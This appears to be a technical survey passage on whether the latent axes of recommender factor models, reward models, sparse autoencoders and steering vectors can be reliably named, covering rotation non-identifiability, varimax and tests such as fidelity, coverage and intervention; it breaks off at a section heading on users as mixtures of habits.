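# Can the Latent Axes of Learned Human Preferences Be Interpreted?

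## What a learned preference space is and what it would take to name its axes

A learned preference space is a vector space, fitted to people's ratings or choices, in which the positions of options, people or both predict what someone will prefer. Film recommenders rely on such spaces, and so do reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score language models' responses. Developers then use those scores to train language models. An axis is any direction in a preference space that somebody proposes as a unit of meaning. It is an open question whether an axis corresponds to a concern a person could name, such as safety, humour or trust in institutions, and the answer depends a good deal on where the axis came from.

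*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with two responses to whether a hot dog is a sandwich. One, written with emoji, is that it depends on individual beliefs. The other is a plain yes, since meat in a split roll makes a sandwich. Suppose a reward model scores the first response at 1.2 and the second at 0.4, and a developer wants to know why before training a language model on such scores. The emoji could account for the gap, but so could the refusal to take a side. The language model will drift towards whatever earned the higher score, so it will use more emoji in the first case and give fewer straight answers in the second.

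Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can accurately predict which of two responses a judge will pick without giving any insight into why. The post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* raises the possibility that swear words might lower the reward and words about weddings raise it, when the developer had hoped to reward helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Developers accept this opacity because they have no formula to use instead. A program can check who won a game of Go, but it has no comparable way to check whether a response is helpful. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat text generation as a decision problem whose reward function is missing and has to come from human data.

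### From ratings and choices to positions

The older kind of preference space comes from tables of ratings, with a row for each user, a column for each film, and most cells empty. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the standard way to fill the gaps. Matrix factorization gives each user u a short vector p_u and each film i a short vector q_i, typically 20 to 100 numbers long, and predicts the rating as their dot product:

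predicted rating = p_u · q_i

The model computes it by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Each coordinate is a latent factor, which measures how much of some quality a film has, or how much a user likes films with plenty of that quality. Both numbers can be negative. To explain the idea, Koren and colleagues draw a map with two hypothetical factors, one running from serious to escapist and the other from films aimed at women to films aimed at men. A fictitious user called Gus sits towards the escapist, male corner, so the model predicts that he will love *Dumb and Dumber* and hate *The Color Purple*. Fitting a model to real data produces only the numbers for each factor, without labels for the qualities they measure.

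Some films are popular with nearly everyone, and some users are harsh about everything. The model accounts for both before any factor comes into play:

predicted rating = μ + b_i + b_u + p_u · q_i

In Koren and colleagues' example, the average rating μ is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average and Joe rates 0.3 below average, so the baseline for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9. The factors explain only departures from that baseline. Fitting chooses all these numbers to minimise the squared error on the known ratings plus a penalty on large values, which keeps the model from fitting noise. This objective does not depend on whether a factor is meaningful.

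People who judge language models usually compare two responses instead of awarding stars, and the Bradley-Terry model connects scores to such choices. If responses y1 and y2 to a prompt x have scores r(x,y1) and r(x,y2), then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r(x,y1)) / [exp(r(x,y1)) + exp(r(x,y2))] = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the hot dog case the gap is 0.8, and the model predicts that people will prefer the first response about 69% of the time. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, because only the gap enters the formula. Training adjusts the reward model so as to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

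Many reward models compute the score in two stages, and Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, build on this. A language model first turns the prompt and response into an embedding φ(x,y), a vector of 2,048 numbers for Google's small Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A final layer then takes a weighted sum:

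r(x,y) = w · φ(x,y)

The gap between two scores is therefore w · Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two embeddings. In this model, a single direction, w, represents the preferences of everyone who contributed comparisons, and the response that lies further along w gets the higher score.

The linear form also lets one write an explanation as a sum. Take any full set of mutually perpendicular axes v_1, v_2, … of length one, and

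w · Δ = (w · v_1)(v_1 · Δ) + (w · v_2)(v_2 · Δ) + …

Each term is the reward's weight on an axis multiplied by the difference between the two responses along that axis. If the axes had trustworthy names, the 0.8 difference in reward might break down into +0.6 for emoji, +0.5 for even-handedness and −0.3 for not giving a straight answer. But the terms add up to 0.8 for any choice of perpendicular axes, even random ones, so the correct total is not evidence that the names are right.

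Choices alone provide limited evidence about the reasons behind them, because two responses can differ in thousands of ways. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes and a focus on the liberal arts influenced the choice, and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet did not. The standard Bradley-Terry model lacks this background knowledge and treats all the differences as equally plausible reasons.

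A single w also has to serve everybody. If one user prefers a formal answer and another prefers a casual one, a shared reward model ends up giving the two answers about the same score and satisfies neither user, as Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, explain. Reward factorization gives each user u a separate set of weights:

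r_u(x,y) = w_u · φ(x,y)

Here φ(x,y) holds the outputs of a modest number of base reward functions shared by all users, instead of the raw embedding. The vector w_u holds the importance user u attaches to each function. Lee and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) allows any real weights, so a high score on a base function can count against a response for some users.

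*LoRe* (2025) resembles matrix factorization because it starts from earlier work on ranking, which assumed that a few underlying dimensions account for the whole table of users' preferences. A new user then needs only a new weight vector, which the system can learn from a few examples. Unlike in the film recommender, a neural network computes φ from the text, so the model can score a response that nobody has rated. Lee and colleagues describe the base functions as preference styles, such as conciseness, formality or empathy. But the shared preference bases in their system start out random and training shapes them to predict choices, so any such description is a hypothesis about what training produced.

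### Where axes come from

To find the principal components of a preference dataset, Luo and colleagues subtract the embedding of each rejected response from the embedding of the chosen one, which gives one difference vector z per comparison, and centre these vectors on zero. The first component is the direction along which the z vectors vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as dimensions. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ, the average of z zᵀ. They solve Σv = λv, where λ is the variance along v.

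The sign of a component is arbitrary because v and −v solve the equation equally well. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine whether a "humour" component represents a preference for jokes or against them, and Luo and colleagues note that one has to consider both directions. Components can also reflect variance unrelated to preference. If the responses in a dataset differ mainly in length, length can dominate the first component even if no annotator cares about it.

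A typical response has some nonzero value on every principal component. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), by contrast, can have far more directions than the space has dimensions, but only a few are active on any one input. The intuition, from Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, is that a large collection of text may span many concepts while a single sentence contains very few. SAEs are also motivated by superposition, in which a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that some of the directions must then overlap, so a reading along one also picks up others.

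The network itself is small. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as an encoder followed by a decoder. For an input vector h, and with ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero) as the nonlinear step,

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature on this input, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises the squared distance between h and its reconstruction ĥ, plus a penalty on the strengths that drives most of them to zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest strengths. Others learn a threshold for each feature and discard anything below it. All of these versions describe a response as a constant plus a weighted sum of feature directions, such as 2.1 times feature 17 plus 0.8 times feature 305.

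Feature 305 still has no name. Peng and colleagues describe a procedure for naming features in which a researcher shows a language model some texts on which the feature is strong and some on which it is weak, then asks what the strong ones have in common. They define a feature as a number that the network computes, and a concept as a quality that a text may or may not have and that somebody can put into words. They call a feature interpretable only when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

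A steering vector starts from the name instead. Someone who wants a direction for politeness collects N pairs of texts, each pair with one prompt and two continuations, one polite and one not. The researcher runs a language model on both texts and records its internal activations at a chosen layer, a⁺ for the polite text and a⁻ for the other. The steering vector, in the form that *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives, is the average difference:

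v = (1/N) Σ (a_i⁺ − a_i⁻)

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) expresses the same quantity as the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones. To use the vector, one adds a multiple of it to the activations at that layer as the model runs, h ← h + αv, where α sets the strength. Since v is an average difference, it also includes whatever else separates the two sets of texts, such as length if the polite continuations happen to be longer.

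One can also choose a list of names and then fit a direction in the embedding space to each, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do with names that a language model proposes.

### What an axis can describe

Labelling an axis "humour" can be a claim about responses, about people or about the computation inside a model, and evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

If the label describes responses, it means that the responses in a dataset differ in how funny they are. Movva and colleagues call such differences measurable preferences, and use "expressed preferences" for the differences that predict which response people chose. If no response in the dataset contains a joke, nobody can learn from the choices whether annotators like jokes. The components and sparse features of response embeddings describe how responses vary, and someone has to relate them to choices to learn what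 annotators prefer.

The label can also mean that people favour or avoid funnier responses. The weights w and w_u and the user vector p_u all estimate this kind of preference. In matrix factorization, a single coordinate has one meaning for films and another for users, which makes the two easy to confuse.

Labelling a model's axis "humour" implies that the model computes something like humour and that its output depends on the result. An embedding may hold enough information for a classifier to identify jokes even if the reward ignores that information, and Shi and colleagues warn that a network need not use a feature just because words describe the feature well. The model's computation also need not match the annotators' reasons. If the thorough answers in a dataset tend to be long, a reward model can predict the choices of people who care about thoroughness by measuring length.

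### Five tests of a named axis

Several groups have proposed standards of evidence for interpretations. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim. The lowest is that an activation carries some information about a feature, and the highest is that an explanation predicts the effects of changes that were not used to build it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder (association, intervention and counterfactual) and argues that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls for interpretations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For the axes of a preference space, these standards suggest five tests: stability, fidelity, coverage, intervention and transfer.

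Stability is the easiest to check. An axis is stable if it returns when the model is refitted from a different random start or on another sample of the same data, ignoring changes in its position in the list, sign and scale. An axis is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Latent factors are not identifiable without further assumptions, because rotating all the user and item vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. A name for an unstable axis describes only one fit of the model and may be wrong after the next update. Stability doesn't show that an axis represents a single attribute, though, because the same mixture of length and formality can return in every fit.

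Fidelity is how well the verbal label predicts where new examples fall on the axis. Movva and colleagues measure it on pairs of responses that they did not use to name the axis. A language model is given the label but not the feature's value, and it marks each pair +1 if the first response shows more of the named quality, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither does. The fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. New examples are needed because a label that fits the five strongest examples may fit them by luck or describe only the extreme end of the axis.

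*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) separates faults that a single correlation can hide. Clarity measures whether texts written to fit the description activate the feature more than ordinary texts do. If P is the chance that a text of the first kind activates the feature more strongly than a text of the second, the score is |2P − 1|, which is 0 when the two kinds are indistinguishable and 1 when they separate perfectly. Responsiveness measures whether natural texts with strong activations contain the concept, and purity measures whether unrelated texts also activate the feature. In one case, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" has the description "belt", which is close but too vague for anyone to write texts from it that activate the feature.

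Every name on a list can be accurate while the list leaves out most of what drives the choices. Coverage is the test for this, and it comes in two forms. Wojtowicz and colleagues ask what share of the variance among options a set of named axes captures, and compare it with the share for an equal number of principal components, which is the most that any set of that size could capture. Movva and colleagues ask how well the features predict choices. They use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guesswork. The share of the available signal is then

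(AUC of the named features − 0.5) / (AUC of the full reward model − 0.5)

so that named features with an AUC of 0.65, against 0.80 for the full model, would cover half of it. The two forms can disagree widely. Emoji may account for very little of the variance among responses and a good deal of the preference. For the developer who wants to know why a score is high, the predictive form is the relevant one, and the uncovered remainder is where an unwelcome reason could sit unnoticed.

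Intervention means changing the axis and seeing whether behaviour changes as the name implies. Puri and colleagues define a measure that they call faithfulness for features inside a language model. They scale a feature's activation up and down, let the model continue a text, and record how often the concept appears. If R_0 is the proportion with the feature set to zero and R_max the highest proportion at any setting, then

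faithfulness = (R_max − R_0) / (1 − R_0)

or zero if no setting raises the proportion. A rise from 20% to 60% gives a score of 0.5. In a linear reward the matter is slightly different, because raising the weight on an axis changes the scores by definition. The informative question is whether the responses that climb the ranking are ones that a reader would call funnier. One can also edit a response so that it loses its emoji and nothing else, and score it again.

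A claim about what a model computes needs this test, unlike a claim about how responses differ. Joshi and colleagues observe that a description can predict when a feature is active without confirming that the feature has any causal role. They add that a successful intervention shows an effect under the tested conditions, but does not prove that the researcher has found the mechanism, or the only one. The developer's original question, whether this response would have lost without its emoji, is harder still. It is on the counterfactual rung because it concerns a particular case under a change that never took place.

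A name transfers if it still holds on material the axis was not fitted on, such as other prompts, other annotators or another model. *SharedSAE* (2026) tests one version of this across language models. It takes descriptions that reach a clarity of at least 0.9 on the model they came from and scores them on the other models. A toy case from Lee and colleagues shows why new material is needed. A translation system has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor" in Spanish, and in its training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that drives the masculine form may be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's sex, which would not. More data from the same source cannot separate the two readings, because they agree on all of it. Preference data have the same weakness. If every joke in a collection of responses is short and every short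 response is a joke, "humour" and "brevity" fit an axis equally well, and separating them requires a response with only one of the two traits, such as a long joke.

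## Why a fitted factor has no fixed meaning on its own

Two sets of latent factors in a recommender can differ completely in meaning and still predict the same rating for every user and every film, so more ratings can't provide a reason to prefer one set over the other. By contrast, a long joke can separate the labels "humour" and "brevity" because only the first applies to it.

A little algebra shows why. Stack the user vectors p_u as the rows of a matrix U and the film vectors q_i as the rows of a matrix V, so that UVᵀ is the table of predicted departures from the baseline. Choose any invertible matrix A, and replace U by UA and V by V(A⁻¹)ᵀ. The new table is

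(UA)(V(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = U A A⁻¹ Vᵀ = UVᵀ

Any invertible matrix A cancels with its inverse. A can therefore rotate the axes, stretch them, reverse their signs, reorder them, or tilt them so they are no longer perpendicular.

### Rotating and stretching the axes

Suppose a model with two factors happens to settle on axes that match action and romance. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees gives each user and film two new coordinates:

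(action + romance)/√2 and (romance − action)/√2

The first axis measures how much of both qualities a film has, and the second measures which one it has more of. Here are a fictitious user, Ana, and three films on both sets of axes.

| | Action | Romance | Both | Romance minus action | Predicted departure for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 1.06 | −0.35 | |
| Car-chase film | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 2.0 |
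| Love story | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| Romantic adventure | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.5 |

Both pairs of columns give the same predictions. On the old axes, Ana likes action a good deal and romance somewhat, while on the new ones she likes films with plenty of both, with a lean towards action. Both descriptions are true, and someone who looked at the highest-scoring films could find a sensible label for any of the four axes. The fidelity test doesn't distinguish between the pairs either, since a person who knows the films could place new ones accurately on all four axes.

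Stretching an axis can also change how similar two films appear without changing any predictions. Engineers often judge similarity by the cosine of the angle between the films' vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Stretching the first axis threefold moves them to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and raises their cosine to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Dividing every user's first coordinate by three keeps every prediction the same. For example, a user at (3, 1) moves to (1, 1), and the predictions for the two films are still 4 and 2.

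Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove that this can happen in real recommender models, depending on the penalty used in training. One common penalty applies to the product of the two learned matrices. Stretching does not change the product, so the scale of each axis remains arbitrary. When there are as many factors as films, one permissible scaling gives every pair of different films a cosine of zero. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, fitted 50 factors, and found that three reasonable scalings of the same solution gave very different patterns of similarity.

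The other penalty adds up the squared entries of each matrix separately, and it leaves only rotations free (including reflections, which reverse a sign). Suppose the squared coordinates on one axis sum to a over the users and b over the films. Multiplying the films' coordinates by d and dividing the users' by d changes that part of the penalty from a + b to a/d² + bd², which is smallest at a single positive value of d. A rotation keeps every vector's length, so it never changes the penalty. This penalty is the usual choice in matrix factorization, but in earlier experiments that Steck and colleagues cite, models fitted with the penalty on the product predicted unseen data better.

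Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training without normalisation. If training forces every item's vector to have length one, stretching an axis generally changes some of those lengths, so the stretched solution is no longer allowed. Normalising after training doesn't fix the problem, because the arbitrary scale has already affected the angles. The argument holds only if the items are varied enough. The two films above, shrunk to length one, could still move to (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32), which also have length one and a cosine of 0.8. A third film at (1, 0) would rule that out, and a real catalogue has plenty of such films.

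The reply justifies using cosines but not naming the axes, since a rotation maps the sphere onto itself. Bouhsine counts it as a merit of the sphere that no direction on it is privileged. This is useful for measuring similarity, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what the third axis means.

Neural networks have the same freedom wherever one layer feeds a linear one. In a reward model r = w · φ, one can multiply the embedding φ by any invertible matrix and adjust w to keep the reward the same. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did this to a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Every predicted label stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' representations changed by 0.13 on average. Roughly eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours remained among its ten nearest (a Jaccard similarity of 0.72).

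### Rules that pick out one set of axes

An analyst who wants definite axes has to add a rule. The most familiar rule is to order the axes by variance, as principal components do. This gives a unique answer, apart from signs, whenever the variances differ, but the answer may not be meaningful. If action and romance vary equally across films and are even slightly correlated, the principal components are exactly the "both" and "romance minus action" axes. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (Bing, He and colleagues, 2025) quotes an older judgement that most such rules are "more or less arbitrary" and have no inherent meaning.

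The ordering also depends on the units. Cain describes whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the data the same variance in every direction. If a network's representations are whitened and its final layer is adjusted to compensate, the network computes the same outputs as before, but its representations no longer have distinguished principal components. Ordering axes by variance is therefore a convention that makes two analyses of the same embedding comparable. It is not evidence that the axes match anything in people's minds.

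A more substantive rule is non-negativity, which forbids coordinates below zero. It rules out the 45-degree rotation in the film example, because that rotation gives the car-chase film a coordinate of −1.41. *Non-negative matrix factorization* applies this rule to both U and V. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) gives the usual standard for success, which is that any two solutions differ only in the order and scale of their factors.

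The rule often falls short of that standard, as *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) notes. Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, give a six-by-six table that has two different exact solutions with three non-negative factors. Its first row is (11, 9, 6, 2, 3, 9). One solution builds that row from two parts of its first factor and three of its second:

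2 × (1, 3, 3, 1, 0, 0) + 3 × (3, 1, 0, 0, 1, 3)

The other solution uses none of its first factor, three parts of its second and one of its third:

3 × (3, 3, 2, 0, 0, 2) + 1 × (2, 0, 0, 2, 3, 3)

An analyst who had named the factors in one solution would have to start again with the other.

Data with values at the boundary of the allowed range can fix the axes. The solution is unique if the vectors on both sides are *sufficiently scattered*. Roughly, they must spread widely enough to enclose a cone that touches every face of the non-negative region, and with r factors this takes at least r − 1 exact zeros on each factor. Vu Thanh and colleagues point out that one side usually fails this condition in recommender systems. They propose keeping the factors within the rating scale, say between 1 and 5, so that values at either limit serve the same purpose as zeros. However, their uniqueness theorem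 assumes a complete table, and most entries in a table of film ratings are missing.

### Varimax and the case for true factors

Sparsity and independence, the remaining candidates, come together in an old technique from psychology. In the 1930s Louis Leon Thurstone wanted to reduce test scores to a few meaningful abilities, and proposed choosing the rotation that leaves the most zeros. Sparse autoencoders rest on a related preference for few active features, though the features they find can vary with the random start. In 1958 Henry Kaiser turned Thurstone's idea into a formula, *varimax*. The analyst first computes principal components, rescales them to equal variance, and then looks for the rotation that maximises

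Σ over axes [ average of x⁴ − (average of x²)² ]

where x is a point's coordinate on the axis. The bracket is the variance of the squared coordinates, which is large when a few points lie far out on an axis and the rest are near zero. With principal components the second term is the same for every rotation, so only the fourth powers matter. The car-chase film and the love story contribute 2⁴ + 2⁴ = 32 on the action and romance axes. On the rotated axes they have four coordinates of size √2, which contribute only 16. The romantic adventure pulls the other way, with 2 against 4, but action and romance still win by 34 to 20.

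Critics regarded rotation as tidying. A theorem published by Anderson and Rubin in 1956 supported them, since it showed that every rotation fits equally well if the factors are Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, answer that the Gaussian case is the exception. They rely on James Clerk Maxwell's result that independent variables have a rotationally symmetric joint distribution only when they are Gaussian. A scatter plot of two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance is a round cloud, which looks the same however it is rotated. If the factors have heavy tails instead, the plot looks like a plus sign. Most points sit near the centre, and the extreme ones lie along the axes because a film that is extreme on one factor is seldom extreme on the other. Rotating this plot by 45 degrees turns the plus sign into an X, so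 the position of the axes can be determined from the data.

The measure of heavy tails is kurtosis, κ, the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian has κ = 3. Suppose all the factors are independent with the same kurtosis and a variance of one, and an axis mixes them with weights a_j whose squares sum to one. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, calculate the average fourth power along that axis as

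3 + (κ − 3) Σ a_j⁴

When the factors have kurtosis κ = 9, a pure factor scores 9 and an equal mixture of two scores 6, so maximising the criterion selects the pure factor. When κ = 3, every mixture scores 3, the same as a pure factor. The rotation varimax picks then depends only on chance variation in the sample, and more data will not help.

Rohe and Zeng assume that the rows of the table (users, say) are independent draws from one distribution, that the factors are independent of one another within a row, and that each factor has kurtosis κ above 3. They also assume unit variance, which only sets the scale. Under these assumptions, principal components followed by varimax recover the true factors as the table grows, up to order and sign. Sparse factors can meet the kurtosis condition, because any variable that is exactly zero more than five-sixths of the time (but not always) has κ above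 3. This gives Thurstone's liking for zeros a statistical justification.

Thurstone also suggested a practical check, plotting the factors in pairs and looking for streaks. Rohe and Zeng did this for the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles. The principal components had streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax lined them up with the axes. That supports using varimax on text. Preferences are a harder case, because the theorem requires people's liking for action to be unrelated to their liking for romance, and tastes are often correlated. The theorem also allows a table of mostly zeros, such as word counts, but a table of mostly missing ratings is different.

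How much data this takes depends on the number of factors, k. Han and Zhang consider an idealised case with no noise, in which the analyst sees the true factors after an unknown rotation. If the kurtosis stays a fixed distance above 3, recovery needs a number of rows n on the order of k², and that is nearly enough. With far fewer rows it fails almost surely when k is large. A recommender with 20 to 100 factors would need something like 400 to 10,000 rows, before constants and logarithmic terms that could raise the figure a good deal. For factors close to Gaussian, Han and Zhang prove that recovery succeeds when n is at least on the order of the larger of

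k log n/(κ − 3)² and k² log² n/(κ − 3)

Reducing κ from 4 to 3.1 multiplies the first by about 100 and the second by about 10. They don't know whether so many rows are necessary.

Rohe and Zeng's theorem concerns the best possible rotation, but Bing and colleagues observe that no existing algorithm is guaranteed to find it. The search can stall at a direction that mixes two or more true factors equally, such as "both" in the film example. Bing and colleagues instead find the axes one at a time. They prove that their search reaches a true factor if it starts near enough to one, n is large compared with k², and the noise is weak compared with the signal.

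### Personalised rewards

The same applies to the factorized reward r_u = w_u · φ. Replacing w_u by Aᵀw_u and φ by A⁻¹φ leaves every user's reward for every response unchanged. If the weights can be any real numbers, as in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, the meaning of a base function is no more fixed than that of a film factor.

Lee and colleagues remove some of the ambiguity by requiring each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Reversing the sign of a base function would make its weights negative. Tripling one base function and dividing its weights by three would mean the weights no longer sum to one, and Vu Thanh and colleagues prove that no rescaling is possible if users' weights vary enough. A weight of 0.8 therefore has a definite size relative to the other weights in the same solution.

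The constraint does not stop the base functions from mixing. Vu Thanh and colleagues show that a factorization with such weights is never identifiable without some further requirement, and they give an explicit recipe for producing alternatives. It moves every user's weights towards equality and pushes the base functions apart to compensate. With two base functions, one version is

w′ = ½w + (¼, ¼)

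φ′₁ = 1.5φ₁ − 0.5φ₂

φ′₂ = 1.5φ₂ − 0.5φ₁

Suppose φ₁ rewards conciseness, φ₂ rewards formality, and a user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A response that scores 2 for conciseness and 0 for formality earns a reward of 1.6. Under the alternative base functions, the same response scores 3 and −1 and the user's weights are 0.65 and 0.35, so the reward is still 1.6. But the first base function now rewards conciseness and penalises formality, and its lower weight makes the user appear to care less about it.

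Lee and colleagues' training loss differs between these two versions. It discounts a predicted preference when the base functions disagree about the pair of responses, and they disagree more after the change. If two responses originally differ by 2 on the first base function and by 0 on the second, the change raises the weighted variance in the loss from 0.64 to 3.64. For pairs that the model already orders correctly, the loss is therefore lower for the original version. But greater agreement between base functions does not guarantee that each one matches a single style.

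If each base function has a pure user, who gives it a weight of one and ignores the rest, then those users' rewards are the base functions. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) defines this property, *separability*, for factorizations in general. *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2020) calls the assumption rather strong, and it seems strong for preferences too, since few people are likely to care about conciseness alone. A weaker assumption is that the users are sufficiently scattered, which still requires some weights to be exactly zero. An analyst can then get a unique answer by picking the solution whose base functions enclose the smallest volume. Lee and colleagues compute weights with a softmax, whose outputs are always above zero, so their system can satisfy either condition only approximately.

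Varimax is not a ready substitute. Weights that sum to one cannot be independent, because a larger share for one leaves less for the others, and Rohe and Zeng point out that this breaks their assumptions. For text, they avoid this problem by letting document length vary, so that the amount of each topic, rather than its share, can be independent of the others. The counterpart for preferences would be how strongly each user feels overall, but the sum-to-one rule discards that information.

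Comparisons from a single person leave a similar ambiguity. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let an expert answer that one option is better, that the two are equal, or that they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. In their model, the answer depends on the sum of the differences across objectives and on how unevenly those differences are spread. Enough comparisons determine the sum. With two objectives, they also determine the separate objectives, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, a continuous family of rotations fits the answers equally well. For example, an option that is better by 3 on speed and equal on safety and comfort would get the same answers as one that differs by 2.73, −0.73 and 1, because the sum and the spread are the same.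 Some other systems avoid the problem by asking about each objective separately, so the axis is already named in the question.

### Which claims survive a change of axes

Any invertible change to the factors preserves the model's predictions, the number of factors and the subspace they span. In the film table, this subspace is the set of all rating patterns that the model can produce by combining its factors. If a weighted sum of the coordinates can predict how funny a film is in one version, some weighted sum can do so in every version. A researcher can therefore say that humour is present somewhere in the space without choosing axes. Rotation also preserves lengths and angles, but stretching does not.

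Claims such as "factor 3 is humour", "Ana scores 2 on factor 3" and "factor 3 matters more than factor 4" can stop being true when the factors are rotated. Even where varimax's conditions hold, the data determine each axis but not its number or sign, so the humour axis might be factor 3 in one fit and factor 7, pointing the other way, in the next. Anyone who names a factor needs to state the rule that fixed the rotation and show that the data meet the rule's conditions.

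## What the factors of recommender systems turn out to mean

The best-known names for latent factors come from the Netflix Prize, a contest announced in 2006 to predict film ratings. Netflix released more than 100 million ratings of about 17,000 films by roughly 500,000 customers. Koren and colleagues, whose team was then leading the contest, factorized the table of ratings and plotted films on the first two factors.

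The first factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or teenage audience (*Half Baked*, *Freddy vs. Jason*) to dramas and fairly serious comedies with strong female leads (*Sophie's Choice*, *Moonstruck*). The second ran from quirky, acclaimed independent films (*Punch-Drunk Love*, *I Heart Huckabees*) to formulaic mainstream ones (*Armageddon*, *Runaway Bride*). The corners made sense too. *Kill Bill* was in the corner where independent met lowbrow, *The Sound of Music* was in the opposite corner, and *The Wizard of Oz*, which appeals to nearly everyone, was in the middle.

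Koren and colleagues chose these names by looking at the plot, and they say that anyone familiar with the films "can see clear meaning" in it. But the plot shows only about thirty films, which they selected. Nobody tried to place other films using the names alone, so we don't know how well the names describe the axes. The rotation problem also applies here. A diagonal axis from *Kill Bill* to *The Sound of Music* would be just as easy to name, perhaps as violent art films against wholesome crowd-pleasers.

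Each name also covers several qualities. The first factor mixes genre, seriousness, intended audience and the sex of the lead, and the plot can't show which of these qualities viewers respond to. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* are next to each other on the plot despite their very different styles. Koren and colleagues point out that both are highly regarded classics by famous directors, and that the third factor separates them. Their models became more accurate as they added factors, up to 1,500 in the largest. They expected some factors to be obvious, such as comedy versus drama, some to be vaguer, such as depth of character development, and others to be "completely uninterpretable".

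### Predicting factors from facts about films

Naming by eye gives no measure of error. Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, obtained one by trying to predict each factor from facts about the films. They factorized 20 million ratings from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings that researchers often use, and gathered genres, directors, keywords and plot devices from IMDB and TV Tropes. For each factor j they trained a predictor f_j, which takes a film's attributes a_i and estimates the film's coordinate. They kept the user's vector p_u as it was:

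shadow rating = p_u1 f_1(a_i) + p_u2 f_2(a_i) + …

They call this a shadow model, and they measured how far its factors and its ratings were from those of the real recommender.

Decision trees, which apply a series of tests to a film, did better than linear formulas on both measures. The difference was much larger for ratings. As the number of factors grew, the linear formulas predicted individual factors better but ratings worse, possibly because small errors in the same direction added up. The most accurate shadow model had 50 factors and trees five levels deep. Datta and colleagues chart the errors without giving numbers, and judge them small enough for the shadow model to replicate the recommender's predictions.

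Latent factors therefore carry a good deal of information about recognisable properties of films. That information isn't enough to name the factors, because a five-level tree can sort films into 32 groups using many different attributes. A factor might be high for horror films, for comedies with one particular keyword, and for little else.

The shadow model has an advantage over naming the factors one by one. If its predictors are linear and fitted by least squares, its explanation of a rating in terms of film attributes doesn't depend on which axes the recommender learned, because rotating the factors rotates the predictors with them and leaves the shadow ratings exactly the same. Tree predictors lack this property, since they split the films separately for each factor. *How to make latent factors interpretable* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2019) instead ties each factor to a known attribute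 before training.

### Users as mixtures of a few habits

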